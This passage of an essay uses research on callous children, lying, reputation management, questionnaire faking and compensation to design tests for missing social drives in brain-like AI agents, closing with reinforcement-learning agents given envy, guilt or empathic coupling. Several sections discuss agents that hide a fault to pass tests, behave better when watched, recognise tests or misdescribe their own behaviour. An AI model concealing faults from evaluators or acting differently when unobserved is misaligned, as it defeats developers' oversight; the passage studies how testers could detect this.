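In research that followed boys from childhood to adolescence, about 10% were highly callous throughout, another 10% only in childhood, and 12% only from adolescence. A screening test that measured childhood callousness perfectly would therefore have flagged about 20% of the boys, half of whom later improved. It would also have missed the 12% who became callous only in adolescence, who made up more than half of the callous adolescents. The boys who stayed callous had more conduct problems, were less fearful, and had experienced more emotional abuse or neglect than those who improved.

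In adolescence, too, low scores for psychopathic traits predict adult outcomes better than high scores do. *Possible Interventions for Preventing the Development of Psychopathic Traits among Children* reports that half of the 13-year-olds whose mothers rated them in the most psychopathic fifth met the criteria for psychopathy at 24, while very few low scorers did. This would make at least a tenth of the whole sample psychopathic, so either the sample or the criteria must have been unusual.

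A low score is more reassuring than a high score is alarming, partly because psychopathy is rare. Low scores may be less reassuring for machines, where faults could be more common. Suppose a test catches 80% of faulty agents and wrongly fails 20% of sound ones. If 5% of agents are faulty, only about 1.3% of those that pass will be faulty. If half are faulty, which seems quite possible for early copies of human drives, 20% of those that pass will be. Both percentages would be higher if some faulty agents had learned to pass the test.

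*Long-term stability of self-reported psychopathic traits in former at-risk adolescents* (Hachtel, Jenkel et al., 2025) compared the answers of 143 people who had lived in Swiss welfare and justice institutions with the answers they gave about ten years earlier. Around a fifth had become reliably less callous and unemotional, and fewer than a tenth had become reliably more so.

A change counted as reliable only if it was larger than measurement error would normally produce:

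threshold = 1.96 × SD × √(2(1 − α))

SD is the spread of the scores, and α is Cronbach's alpha. With an SD of 2.08 and an α of .70, the threshold was 3.16 points, while the average score fell by only about one point. Many people in the "no reliable change" group may therefore have changed somewhat. If repeated trials on a machine raised α to .95, the threshold would fall to about 1.3 points. The Swiss result has another weakness, which more precise scores would not fix. Only 203 of the 511 people who had agreed to further contact answered, and those whose lives had gone badly may have been harder to reach.

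### Inheritance and upbringing

Twin studies can help show why some children stay callous. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. Identical twins should therefore be more alike than fraternal twins if genes explain the similarity, and about equally alike if the shared home explains it.

Takahashi, Pease and colleagues (2020), in *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits*, analysed mothers' ratings of 8,958 twin pairs from age 7 to 16. Genetic differences accounted for 76.5% of the variation in children's starting level of these traits and 43.6% of the variation in how the traits changed afterwards. Parents' ratings of twins at ages 2 and 3 also showed genetic effects and no significant effect of the shared home.

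In the Colorado twin study, by contrast, Rhee and colleagues traced the link between observed disregard and later antisocial behaviour to the shared environment. That study examined a link between two kinds of behaviour, whereas the other examined the level of a trait. The method may also matter, because a mother who thinks of her identical twins as a unit may rate them as more alike than they are, which would inflate the genetic share.

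High heritability does not mean that an innate drive is missing. Heritability describes differences between people in a particular population, so a drive that every child had in equal strength would contribute nothing to it. We can also infer little from it about the effects of a very different upbringing, such as an AGI would have.

Most children get their genes and their upbringing from the same parents, but adoption separates the two. The American Early Growth and Development Study follows 561 children who moved to adoptive families soon after birth, typically at two days old. Biological mothers reported their own history of severe antisocial behaviour. When the children were 18 months old, researchers filmed many of the adoptive mothers during a three-minute tidying task and counted remarks such as "good job". At 27 months, the adoptive mothers rated the children's callous-unemotional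 behaviour.

Children whose biological mothers had more serious antisocial histories were slightly more callous (β = .16), although those mothers had not raised them. Children whose adoptive mothers praised them more were slightly less callous (β = −.19), and this held after adjusting for their callousness at 18 months. The biological mother's history predicted callousness when the adoptive mother gave little praise (β = .24), but hardly at all when she gave a lot (β = .01).

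These effects are small, and few of the children had serious problems. The adoptive families were also unusually well off. Some of the effects counted as inherited may come from pregnancy, although the researchers adjusted for complications. Praise for tidying probably reflects a generally warm relationship, so the result doesn't show that a developer should reward an agent for each kind act.

Later evidence makes the effect of parenting less certain. In *Less Positive Parenting Appears to be a Consequence, Rather Than a Cause*, Di Dio, Shewark and colleagues (2026) concluded from a longitudinal twin study that youth antisocial behaviour makes parents less positive, not the reverse. Warmth might still reduce callousness in toddlers, even if it has little effect on later delinquency.

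### Low fear and low affiliation

The Sensitivity to Threat and Affiliative Reward (STAR) model, which Rebecca Waller and Nicholas Wagner published in 2019, is the theory about humans that comes closest to describing a missing drive. It traces callous-unemotional traits to low sensitivity to threat combined with little pleasure in being close to people.

Suppose a boy grabs a toy from another child, who cries, and the boy's mother looks angry. Most children find both reactions unpleasant, and so learn that grabbing causes harm. *Identifying prospective temperament predictors of callous-unemotional traits using machine learning* explains that a child with little fear learns much less from this, because distress, anger and punishment all affect him less. If he enjoyed closeness, he would still have a reason to make up with the other child. A child who lacks both motives has little basis for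 developing a conscience.

The child's temperament can then make his surroundings worse. For example, parents may hug a toddler less if he never wants a hug. *The Emotionally Sensitive Child-Adverse Parenting Experiences-Allostatic (Over)Load (ESCAPE-AL) Model* describes the STAR account as one in which an inherited tendency both interacts with and shapes harsh or cold care.

Further work with the adoptive families supports the model, finding that fearlessness and low affiliation in biological mothers were associated with callous behaviour in the children they had placed for adoption. Among about 2,000 Swedish children, those who became less callous between preschool and early school age also became less fearless, but these parallel changes cannot show which came first.

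STAR and Byrnes's model overlap, but in Byrnes's model low arousal alone could weaken both social drives, whereas STAR requires two separate weaknesses. The models also seem to differ on an agent that has working social drives but no fear. In Byrnes's model, Sympathy Reward could teach such an agent not to hurt people. If much of that learning depends on fear, as in STAR, designers who left fear out could get a more callous agent than they expected. Nobody has tested this in a brain-like AGI, and an experiment would have to weaken fear while leaving the social drives intact.

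Some callous children do not fit the STAR picture because they are anxious and often have a history of adversity. Researchers call their callous traits secondary and those of fearless children primary. In a large twin sample that the ESCAPE-AL paper describes, the heritability of the two kinds did not differ significantly, which does not support the idea that primary traits come from genes and secondary traits from experience. Neither a high callousness score nor a history of adversity shows how a child became callous.

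### Neglect in Bucharest's institutions

Researchers could not ethically assign children to neglect, but the Bucharest Early Intervention Project assigned some already neglected children to foster care. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* reports that the project recruited 136 children from six Romanian institutions at an average age of 22 months, excluding those with genetic syndromes or fetal alcohol syndrome. Researchers drew names from a hat to decide who would move to trained foster families and who would stay in ordinary institutional care. Another 72 children, who had always lived with their own families, served as a comparison group.

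*Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* reports that average callousness scores at age 12 did not differ significantly between the foster group and the ordinary-care group. However, children in ordinary care were 7.2 times as likely to score above the cut-off for high callousness.

Foster care may have prevented extreme cases without changing most children. But the sevenfold figure needs caution because it appears only when researchers divide the scale in two, and such a result can depend on a few children near the cutoff. The experiment may also have underestimated the harm of neglect, because the project did not stop children from leaving institutions and many in the ordinary-care group later moved to families.

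Foster care helped boys more than girls. For boys, part of the benefit was associated with how well caregivers had responded to their distress at 42 months, but caregivers' general warmth did not explain it. If this finding is replicated, the important experience may be having someone respond when one is upset, which an AGI that learned about people only from videos would never have.

Neglect may impair learning as well as withhold experience. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression*, another paper on the Bucharest children, links early deprivation to poorer associative learning (learning which things go together) and, through it, to social problems. Byrnes's predictors depend on this kind of learning. A neglected child could therefore have normal drives but too little practice with people and a reduced ability to benefit from more practice.

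Help that comes late may then do little. The same review describes a six-week compassion course for adolescents in foster care, with an average age of 14.7, which produced no significant difference in callousness. But the course was short and the trial had a data collection error, so it cannot establish that care stops helping after a certain age.

### Early damage to the prefrontal cortex

In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain that is important for emotional learning, had been damaged in childhood. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* reports that both patients, aged 20 and 23 at follow-up, lacked empathy and behaved amorally. It also cites evidence that brain damage early in life tends to impair social and moral reasoning more, and general thinking less, than later damage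 does.

In Byrnes's scheme, this region belongs to the Learning Subsystem, and the innate drives are elsewhere. The patients could therefore have had working drives but been unable to turn their signals into lasting concern. *The neurobiology of moral sense* adds that attempts to correct the behaviour of people with such early damage repeatedly fail, as one would expect if they cannot learn from the correction.

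Two patients cannot show how often this happens, and people who recover well from a childhood injury are less likely to appear in case reports. An accident or operation may also change how a family treats a child. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* (Boes, Grafft and colleagues, 2011) partly avoids this last problem by describing a 14-year-old boy with psychiatric problems who was born with a malformation in the region. But he also had neurological problems, which could have affected his upbringing.

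### What a failed test can diagnose

An agent that ignores the woman with the trapped hand could resemble a fearless child, a neglected child or one of Anderson's patients. Repeating the test can show that the agent fails consistently, but it cannot identify the cause, and each cause needs a different repair. The human parallels in the table are loose because none of these cases isolates a single cause.

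| What is at fault | Nearest human case | Repair in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| The drive | Inherited low fear and low affiliation | Correct the reward function and retrain |
| The experience | Institutional neglect | Add the missing experience, possibly from early in training |
| The learning machinery | Early prefrontal damage | Fix the predictors or the parts that learn from them |

The wrong repair could make things worse. If an agent has never learned to tell people from dolls, doubling its Sympathy Reward may make it care twice as much about dolls.

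### Retraining to find the cause

Developers could save an agent's starting state and train several copies that differ in one respect, whereas psychologists cannot raise the same person more than once.

1. Some copies get the same drives and the same upbringing, with only the random elements of training changed. If these pass, the original failure was partly chance.
2. Others keep the drives and get a richer upbringing, with more people who respond to them.
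3. Others keep the upbringing and get a corrected or stronger social drive.
4. Others keep both and get a different learning system.

Researchers have already removed drives on purpose from small artificial agents, which is a simpler version of the third comparison. Before trying the fourth comparison, it would make sense to check whether the agent learns normally from rewards unrelated to people. If it does, a general learning fault is less likely, though the social predictors could still be faulty.

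The adoption results suggest that developers should also change an agent's drive and experience together. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an agent's concern equals the strength of its drive times the quality of its experience, and that it needs at least 0.5 to pass. With both at 0.5, it scores 0.25 and fails, but raising either to 1 lets it pass. The failure then has no single cause, and developers can choose the repair with fewer side effects.

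The effect of timing needs a separate test, in which developers could add the missing experience to copies saved at different stages and see whether it stops working after some point. In Bucharest, the children's age at placement was confounded with how long they had spent in an institution and what had happened to them there.

Developers would have to evaluate all the copies on tests that played no part in their retraining. Otherwise, they might just select the upbringing that teaches an agent to pass. If the agents could suffer, deliberately neglecting some of them during their upbringing would also be open to much the same ethical objection as doing it to children.

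Developers would probably use smaller agents and shorter runs to save money, and these could miss the fault. *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* notes that the effects of early damage may appear only later in life, once the brain has matured and social demands have grown. Similarly, a small agent that copes well with one workbench and one colleague might show no sign of a problem that would appear in a large agent dealing with hundreds of people.

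## How people conceal or compensate for a missing response

An agent with a missing drive could learn to pass a test every time, either by hiding the fault or by reaching the usual result another way. People do both. In one well-studied example, children start lying early and get better at it over several years, which gives some idea of how long a simple test of honesty keeps working.

### When children begin to lie

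When children start lying depends on what counts as deception. Elena Hoicka and her colleagues surveyed the parents of more than 750 children up to 47 months old. About a quarter of the children deceived in some way before 10 months and half did by 17 months, according to Nautilus' *Babies Learn the Art of Deception Before Their First Birthday*. But the survey counted 16 kinds of deception, including withholding information, and a parent can mistake a baby's game for a trick.

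*Emergence of Lying in Very Young Children* (Evans and Lee, 2013) reports a guessing game played with 65 children aged two and three. Each child sat facing away from a table and guessed two toys from their noises, such as a quack for a duck. For the third toy, the experimenter played unrelated music, told the child not to turn round, and rummaged in a bin for a minute with her back turned. Hidden cameras recorded whether the child peeked. The experimenter then covered the toy and asked whether the child had peeked and what the child thought it was.

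*Lying is common at age two, becomes the norm by three* (Jarrett, 2013) describes a study in which four in five young children peeked after being told not to. About a quarter of the two-year-olds who peeked denied it, as did 90% of those over 43 months. The 90% was only nine of ten children, according to *Why be Skeptical?* (2014), a post on the blog The Secular Frontier that goes through the data. *Peeking and lying in the temptation resistance paradigm in 2.5-year-olds* (Białecka-Pikul, Białek and colleagues, 2022) is a better guide. Its review of earlier studies reports that 20–30% of peekers denied peeking at age two, 50–60% at four and more than 80% after five.

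Talwar and Lee (2008), in *Social and Cognitive Correlates of Children's Lying Behavior*, ran a similar experiment with children aged 3 to 8. The Artful Parent's *Children who start lying around three or four* reports that 82% of the 150 children peeked and 64% of the peekers denied it. In this experiment, where the children had first promised to tell the truth, the rate of denial did not differ much with age.

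Białecka-Pikul and colleagues tested whether 252 children aged two and a half would admit to peeking. About 35% peeked, and 27% of those denied it. But 40% of the children who had not peeked said that they had, so about half of the children who said "yes" had done nothing wrong. Some of the toddlers who seemed honest in earlier studies may have just been agreeing with an adult. A tester who wants to know whether an agent owns up to harm should also question it about harm it did not cause.

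### Keeping a lie consistent

Young children find it easier to deny peeking at a toy than to keep up the lie. Of those who lied to Evans and Lee, 76% then named the toy when the experimenter asked what it was. PsyPost reports a rate of about 80% for liars aged three and four, 70% at five, and 50% at six and seven.

Children who want to seem ignorant have to keep track of what the adult believes they know. Psychologists call this second-order belief understanding. In *Lying in the Elementary School Years*, Talwar, Gordon and Lee (2007) studied how it relates to deception in 172 children aged 6 to 11. At about seven or eight, children generally become able to keep fooling an adult who asks follow-up questions.

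Younger children may be more honest partly because they are worse at lying. Evans and Lee found that children who did better on a task that required them to ignore large pictures and point to small ones were more likely to lie. But this kind of mental control explains only part of the difference. A meta-analysis that Białecka-Pikul and colleagues cite found that it correlated weakly with lying in general and more strongly with keeping a lie going.

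If a brain-like AGI developed in the same order, follow-up questions would expose its lies for a while and then stop working. But a machine that had read a great deal could understand what testers believe long before it had anything to hide, so even its first lie might be convincing.

### Behaviour with and without an audience

Children also change what they do when someone is watching. Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello (2012), in *Five-Year Olds, but Not Chimpanzees, Attempt to Manage Their Reputations*, gave 96 five-year-olds a sheet to fill with stickers. In one task, the child was a sticker short and could take one from a sheet meant for another child. In the other, the child had a spare sticker and could leave it for a child whose sheet lacked one. Half the children did their task alone, and the rest did it while another child watched from 1.5 metres away. The watcher was from a different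 group at the day-care centre and listened to an audiobook so that the two would not talk.

In *Young Children Are More Generous When Others Are Aware of Their Actions* (Leimgruber, Shaw and colleagues, 2012), 32 five-year-olds decided whether a classmate received four stickers or one. The child's own share was the same either way. For half of the children, a screen hid the classmate. On half of the trials, the stickers were in opaque containers, so only the choosing child knew the options.

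| Behaviour | Watched | Unwatched | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child leaves a spare sticker (Engelmann and colleagues) | 28% | 11% | +17 |
| Child takes another child's sticker (Engelmann and colleagues) | 4% | 24% | −20 |
| Child gives four stickers (Leimgruber and colleagues) | 67% | 14% | +53 |
| Chimpanzee makes food available to another (Engelmann and colleagues) | 34% | 36% | −2 |
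| Chimpanzee puts another's food out of reach (Engelmann and colleagues) | 20% | 23% | −3 |

In the third row, "watched" means the classmate could see both the child and the stickers, and "unwatched" means she could see neither. When the classmate could see only one of the two, children gave four stickers 30% of the time. The first row is the weakest result for children, because a difference that size could fairly easily arise by chance (p = .07, one-sided).

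The difference between watched and unwatched behaviour is a rough measure of concern for reputation. Sympathy, habit and a wish to follow rules should affect both conditions about equally, so subtracting one rate from the other should remove most of their influence. This works only if the audience changes nothing else. Seeing a classmate might, for example, increase a child's sympathy for her. Leimgruber and colleagues could partly rule this out because children who could see their classmate were still ungenerous when the containers were opaque.

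A tester would need to measure the rate of a behavior when no one is watching, as well as how much an observer changes it. The 14 chimpanzees behaved the same with or without a dominant male watching, but so would an agent with neither a drive to help nor a concern for reputation. Toddlers also help whether or not anyone is watching, so concern for reputation seems to develop after helping begins.

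Indifferent children would have made the generous choice about half the time, as in the Swiss prosocial game, so the 14% suggests that most of these children preferred giving less, even though they would have lost nothing by giving more. Leimgruber and colleagues suggest that calling the task a game and letting children collect points towards a prize made them competitive. If so, the audience may have suppressed an unfriendly motive without adding a friendly one, and the experiment cannot tell whether it suppressed the first or added the second. An agent with a social drive of the wrong sign could look good in public for the same reason.

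### Looking fair while taking more

Some older children try to appear fair while favouring themselves. Shaw, Montinari and colleagues (2014) studied this in several experiments in *Children develop a veil of fairness*. Yale Daily News' *Fairness develops early, Yale study finds* (2012) describes one version. An adult gave a child two chocolate bars and set aside two for somebody else. The child could keep a fifth bar, give it away or throw it out, and only throwing it out left the shares equal. Most children aged 6 to 8 acted fairly when the experimenter knew their choice, but fewer did when she did not.

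In another experiment, children could assign two unequal prizes directly or flip a coin in private. Older children were much more likely than younger ones to use the coin. But they were just as likely to get the better prize, because they reported winning the flip more often than expected by chance.

The coin reveals lying in a group without catching anyone. If all the children flip a fair coin once, half should lose. If a fraction *L* of the losers claim to have won, the share who report winning is

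*r* = ½ + ½*L*, so *L* = 2*r* − 1.

Suppose 80% of participants report winning a fair coin flip. Then about 60% of those who lost lied. Repeated flips would give an estimate of how often a single machine lies about losing, but only if it flips every time and never reports a win as a loss.

One of the co-authors, Francesca Gino, later faced accusations of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. This paper appears in Many Co-Authors, a project in which her collaborators can record who collected the data for their joint studies. A listing is not evidence of a problem, and she was not involved in the experiments by Engelmann and Leimgruber.

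Children also manage their reputations before they can explain doing so. *Being honest won't pay* reports that five-year-olds kept most of their stickers and then exaggerated their generosity to a peer. It also reports that seven-year-olds begin to predict that others will lie for the sake of reputation, but five-year-olds do not. Asking an agent whether it is trying to make a good impression may therefore reveal little, even if it answers sincerely.

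### An audience in the mind

Some concern for reputation persists when people are alone. *The Emergence of Lying for Reputational Concerns in 5-Year-Olds* cites evidence that children cheat less after an adult tells them they have a good reputation, even when nobody is watching. In Byrnes's account, people get some Approval Reward just from imagining how others would see them. Approval-seeking would then affect the unwatched rate too, so the difference between the watched and unwatched rates would understate how much the agent cares about approval.

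Pictures of eyes have mixed effects on children's generosity. Fujii, Takagishi and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Direct and Indirect Monitoring on Generosity Among Preschoolers*, found that 42 five-year-olds gave more when the experimenter watched them, but not when a screen showed a pair of staring eyes. *Early Reputation Management* reports that three-year-olds were more generous after seeing eyes. A tester who wants a clear difference would do better to use a real observer than a picture of eyes.

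If one agent went through 100 watched and 100 unwatched trials, a 17-point difference in helping would have a standard error of about 5 points. That precision would not help if the agent never believed it was alone, which is a serious worry for a machine that knows its developers keep logs. Research on AI systems that recognise tests is more directly relevant to this problem.

### Faking a questionnaire

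An adult can fake answers on a questionnaire more easily than a child can keep a story straight, because the socially acceptable answer is usually obvious. Robinson and Rogers (2015), in *Empathy Faking in Psychopathic Offenders*, note that offenders may hide a lack of empathy so that assessors do not see them as callous towards their victims. Watts (2015) quotes the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who wrote that the typical psychopath makes an especially good first impression. Watts adds that many researchers distrust psychopathic people's reports about themselves because such people can lack insight as well as deceive. An agent could likewise report a concern for others that it wrongly believes it has.

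To measure faking, researchers compare ordinary answers with answers from people told to make a good impression. They check whether the psychopathy score falls and whether the change shows up on a validity scale, a set of items that catches implausible claims, such as never having been annoyed with anyone.

Kelsey, Rogers and Robinson (2015), in *Self-Report Measures of Psychopathy*, tested jail detainees with moderate and high levels of psychopathy on three questionnaires. The detainees managed to present themselves favourably. Only the revised Psychopathic Personality Inventory has validity scales, so an assessor using either of the other two gets no built-in warning.

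John Edens and colleagues (2001) had students complete an earlier version of that inventory both honestly and while faking. The students could make themselves look less psychopathic, and a scale that measures claims to unlikely virtues identified many of the faked forms but missed a good number. The students had little to lose if caught. A prisoner hoping for release has a stronger motive to fake, and to do it carefully by admitting to a few small faults. Such a scale can also wrongly flag someone who really is unusually considerate.

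Records help because the person being assessed can't change them by answering differently. If a man says he has never hurt anyone and his file contains two convictions for assault, the assessor has good reason to doubt his other answers. *Can we use Hare's psychopathy model within forensic and non-forensic populations* notes that the PCL-R is of limited use in the general population, where people have no clinical history for a rater to check. Informants such as a wife or cellmate help because they see how a man acts when no psychologist is present, which is a version of the unwatched condition. Neither records nor informants can reveal what a person has hidden from everybody.

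This makes an empathy questionnaire nearly useless as a test of an agent's drives. The answers could still be worth collecting, because comparing them with the agent's logs can reveal a second problem, that the agent describes its own behavior inaccurately. For example, an agent might claim to drop everything when someone is hurt, while its logs show that it kept sorting parts through three accidents.

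### Reaching the same result by another route

People can also produce the expected behaviour through an unusual mechanism, without meaning to mislead anyone. Psychologists call this compensation, and much of the research on it concerns autism. Many autistic people care a great deal about others but have difficulty reading them or showing concern in the way others expect, so autism should not be mistaken for a lack of concern. Researchers use the term camouflaging for hiding or working around autistic traits in company. People may do this to avoid bullying or to keep a job, and it is not fraud. The research is relevant here only because it shows that two mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

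Laura Hull and colleagues published the Camouflaging Autistic Traits Questionnaire in 2019, after testing it with 354 autistic and 478 non-autistic adults. Its 25 statements, each rated from 1 to 7, fall into three groups. Compensation means using strategies to get around a difficulty, such as copying other people's expressions. Masking means hiding autistic traits, and assimilation means forcing oneself to fit in. Non-autistic people camouflage too, so a high score does not diagnose autism. The questionnaire relies on self-report, so it measures the effort people notice making. It cannot show whether that effort works or detect a strategy that has become automatic.

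Lucy Livingston and colleagues looked for compensation by comparing test results with behavior. In *Good social skills despite poor theory of mind* (2019), they tested 136 autistic adolescents on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and feel, and assessed their social behavior in a standard observation session. Some did poorly on theory of mind but showed few social difficulties in the session. These "high compensators" had higher IQs and better executive function (the ability to plan, switch tasks and hold back a response) than adolescents who did poorly on both. They also reported more anxiety.

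If cleverer adolescents simply behaved better socially, whatever their theory of mind, the same differences should appear between those with good and poor social behaviour among adolescents with good theory of mind. Livingston and colleagues found no such differences in that group, which supports the idea of compensation. The method can still misclassify people, because a teenager who underperformed on the theory of mind task that day would look like a compensator. The anxiety could be a result of compensating or a reason for it.

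In a second paper from 2019, *Compensatory strategies below the behavioural surface in autism*, Livingston, Punit Shah and Francesca Happé asked adults to describe their strategies. They distinguished shallow compensation, such as laughing when others laugh, from deep compensation, such as using logic to work out what somebody is thinking. Deep compensation is more flexible and would be harder for an observer to notice.

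An agent without Sympathy Reward might similarly learn that when a colleague cries out, it should put down the part and free her hand. It need not intend to deceive anyone. It would know what to do but lack concern for her, so its help would depend on some other motive for following the rule, such as a wish for approval. This is nearly the reverse of the adolescents in Livingston's study, who had difficulty working out what others think rather than caring about them. Offenders who empathise only when instructed are a closer human parallel.

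### What exposes compensation

Anything that interferes with reasoning should weaken a response that depends on deliberate reasoning more than a spontaneous one. The most evidence is for time pressure, though much of it comes from research on lying. Kristina Suchotzki and colleagues (2017) combined more than a hundred experiments and found that people take clearly longer to lie than to tell the truth. The difference shrank when participants tried to beat the test.

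Hurry also reduces help from people who presumably have normal drives. In a 1973 experiment, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students past a man slumped and coughing in a doorway. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who thought they were late. A tester who rushed an agent and saw it walk past would therefore learn little about its social drives. An AGI might also think so fast that any deadline short enough to prevent reasoning would be too short for it to act.

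The evidence on divided attention is mostly indirect. Livingston's results suggest that good executive function helps people compensate, so a second task that uses it up should make compensation harder. But Dana Schneider and colleagues (2012) found that a demanding second task also disrupts ordinary adults' spontaneous tracking of what someone else believes, so failure under load does not by itself show that a person was compensating.

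A comparison task would make both methods more useful. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a second job lowers an agent's sorting accuracy by 10 points and its rate of unprompted help by 50. If an agent with a drive known to work loses 10 points on both, the first agent's help probably depends on something that takes more effort than a working drive. However, it is difficult to find an agent whose drive is known to work. Practice would also weaken the method, since a strategy that an agent has used thousands of times may take hardly any attention.

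Unexpected questions expose children's lies well. A four-year-old who has an answer ready for "Did you peek?" often has none for "What do you think it is?" The evidence that new situations expose compensation is weaker, and comes largely from autistic people's own accounts of strategies that work in familiar company and fail elsewhere. The reasoning is still sound, because a rule learned from one set of situations may not cover the next. For example, an agent that has learned to respond to cries might not respond to a hurt colleague who stays silent to avoid waking a sleeping child.

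An agent with a working drive could also fail this test if its learned predictors had never been trained on examples of silent pain. A failure would therefore be much stronger evidence against a working drive if the agent's internal representations showed that it knew the person was hurt.

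## Artificial agents with built-in social drives

Small artificial agents are the only subjects in which the experimenter knows the true state of a social drive, because the experimenter wrote it into the reward function. The experimenter can also delete the drive, retrain the agent and compare the results. In research on people, nobody can check whether a test gave the right answer. If a child comforts her mother, or a prisoner ignores a crying face, a psychologist can run more tests, but those are open to the same doubts.

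These agents learn by reinforcement learning in simple simulated worlds. They are far less capable than a brain-like AGI would be, and knowing an agent's drive isn't enough to predict what the agent will learn from it. But experimenters can use them to help find out which tests detect a known fault and which miss it.

### Envy and guilt in two apple games

Fehr and Schmidt's formula, which helped explain how children divide sweets, later became a reward function. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, built it into agents at the AI company DeepMind. For a group of *N* agents, the reward of agent *i* is

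*U*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − α/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ, 0) − β/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ, 0)

where *r* is what an agent has collected and the sums run over every other agent *j*. As before, α penalises having less than others and β penalises having more. Hughes and colleagues loosely call these envy and guilt.

The strongest results came from an envy weight of α = 5 and a guilt weight of β = 0.05. Suppose one agent collects six apples and another collects two. If the first agent has only the guilt term, its reward is 6 − 0.05 × 4 = 5.8. If the second has only the envy term, its reward is 2 − 5 × 4 = −18. In the main games, each agent could also fire a beam that subtracted 1 from its own total and 50 from its target's. If the envious agent used the beam, its own total would fall to 1 and the other's to −44. It would no longer be behind, so its reward would rise from −18 to 1, which gives an envious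 agent a strong reason to punish.

Groups of five agents played two games, and selfish agents did badly in both. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch never recovers once the agents pick it bare.

Guilt greatly improved cooperation in Cleanup, where two of the five guilty agents regularly cleared the waste, but it made only a small difference in Harvest. Envy didn't improve cooperation in Cleanup but greatly improved it in Harvest, where a single envious agent was enough because it fined the others when they picked too much.

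Good results for a group are weak evidence about the drives of its members. In Harvest, the apples lasted because one agent was avoiding a penalty for being behind and the others were avoiding its fines. Those fines wasted much of what the group collected. Someone who measured only how long the apples lasted might wrongly conclude that the group cared about its future.

The guilty agents had a different weakness: others could easily exploit them. Guilt worked only when most of the group had it. An AGI without jealousy might be similarly exploited by less scrupulous agents. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) try to solve this problem with agents that give gifts but adjust their generosity to their relationship with the recipient.

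The envy or guilt signal also stopped helping when Hughes and colleagues delayed it. A copy of a human drive could therefore have the right sign, strength and target and still fail because it responded too late. This failure would not show up in a log that recorded only the total penalty in each episode.

Hughes and colleagues also gave their agents a task similar to the children's sharing games. Two agents were in separate rooms, and one could press a button.

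- In *Dictate apples*, the button sent all its remaining apples to the other agent.
- In *Give apples*, it added apples to the poorer agent's room at no cost to the richer one.
- In *Take apples*, it let the poorer agent remove the richer one's remaining apples, without gaining any.

The selfish agents had no reason to press any of the buttons and behaved accordingly. Guilty agents pressed significantly more often in the first two games, and envious agents pressed in the third. Button presses therefore distinguished agents with different drives. The researchers knew those drives in advance, which is not possible in studies of children. But they also knew which agent was which, and they had chosen games that would bring out exactly these drives.

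### Feeding a hungry partner

Byrnes's Sympathy Reward depends on how another person feels, not on how much that person owns. Yoshida and Man (2024) come closer to this in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*. Their agents are homeostatic, meaning they try to keep an internal variable, here energy, near a set point. The drive *D* measures how far an agent's energy is from that point, and the agent earns reward when *D* falls.

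To add a social drive, the researchers made one agent's drive depend partly on its partner's:

*D* = *D*(own) + 0.5 × *D*(partner)

The simplest version copies an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has food, and at each step it can either eat or pass some to a partner that has none. Each agent's energy is high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step. The episode ends if either agent stays low for ten steps. Low energy raises an agent's drive by about 2.9 compared with high energy. With the coupling, feeding a hungry partner therefore lowers the possessor's own drive by about 1.5, half as much as feeding itself when hungry.

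Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of possessor: one that could see its partner's energy, one with the coupling alone, one with both, and one with neither. Only the two with the coupling learned to keep both agents alive. The possessor that could see its partner's energy but had no coupling hardly ever passed food.

The possessor that had the coupling but could not see its partner's energy passed food very often, whether or not the partner needed it. The possessor that had the coupling and could see its partner's energy passed food mainly when that energy was low. Counting gifts alone could give the first agent a higher score. A test should instead compare help when it is needed with help when it is not, as in the dropped-marker experiments.

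The same pattern appeared in two larger worlds. In one, the possessor had to carry food along a row of five squares. In the other, both agents moved around a field, and occasionally an accident left one unable to move until the other brought food. Agents without the coupling did not learn to help in either world.

### A distorted drive that partly works

In these experiments, the coupling used the partner's true energy level, which no real agent could see. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) instead had each agent display an "expression", a set of five numbers that depended on its energy. The possessor trained a small decoder to infer its own energy from its own expression, then applied it to its partner's expression.

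This resembles Byrnes's account of predictors that learn from one's own displeasure and then respond to someone else's. The method worked here because both agents expressed hunger in exactly the same way. An AGI and a person would express their states differently, so a decoder trained on the AGI's own expressions might misread people.

In comparison runs, the decoder kept its random starting values, so the possessor's drive responded to its partner's expression, but the possessor had never learned what the expression meant. The table gives the average number of steps that both agents survived on the row of squares. Ranges cover two ways of giving the possessor its partner's expression.

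| Possessor | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the expression, no coupling | 342–356 | 295–368 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,625–2,812 | 1,125–1,182 |

A partner that started at the set point and never ate would starve after about 333 steps, so the uncoupled possessors provided almost no help. Possessors with an untrained decoder did much better, although their social drive was badly distorted. Yoshida and Man had not expected this result and could not fully explain it. It did not appear in the simpler food-sharing game. A random decoder's output may still change as the partner gets hungrier, which would be enough to prompt some feeding.

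With a pass mark of twice an uncoupled pair's survival time, the average possessor with an untrained decoder would have passed. The margins of error are wide, particularly for coupling alone (2,147 ± 558 with training and 1,628 ± 795 without), so training may not have helped much in that case. Survival time is therefore a fairly good test for a missing drive but a poor one for a distorted drive.

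### Rescue at a price

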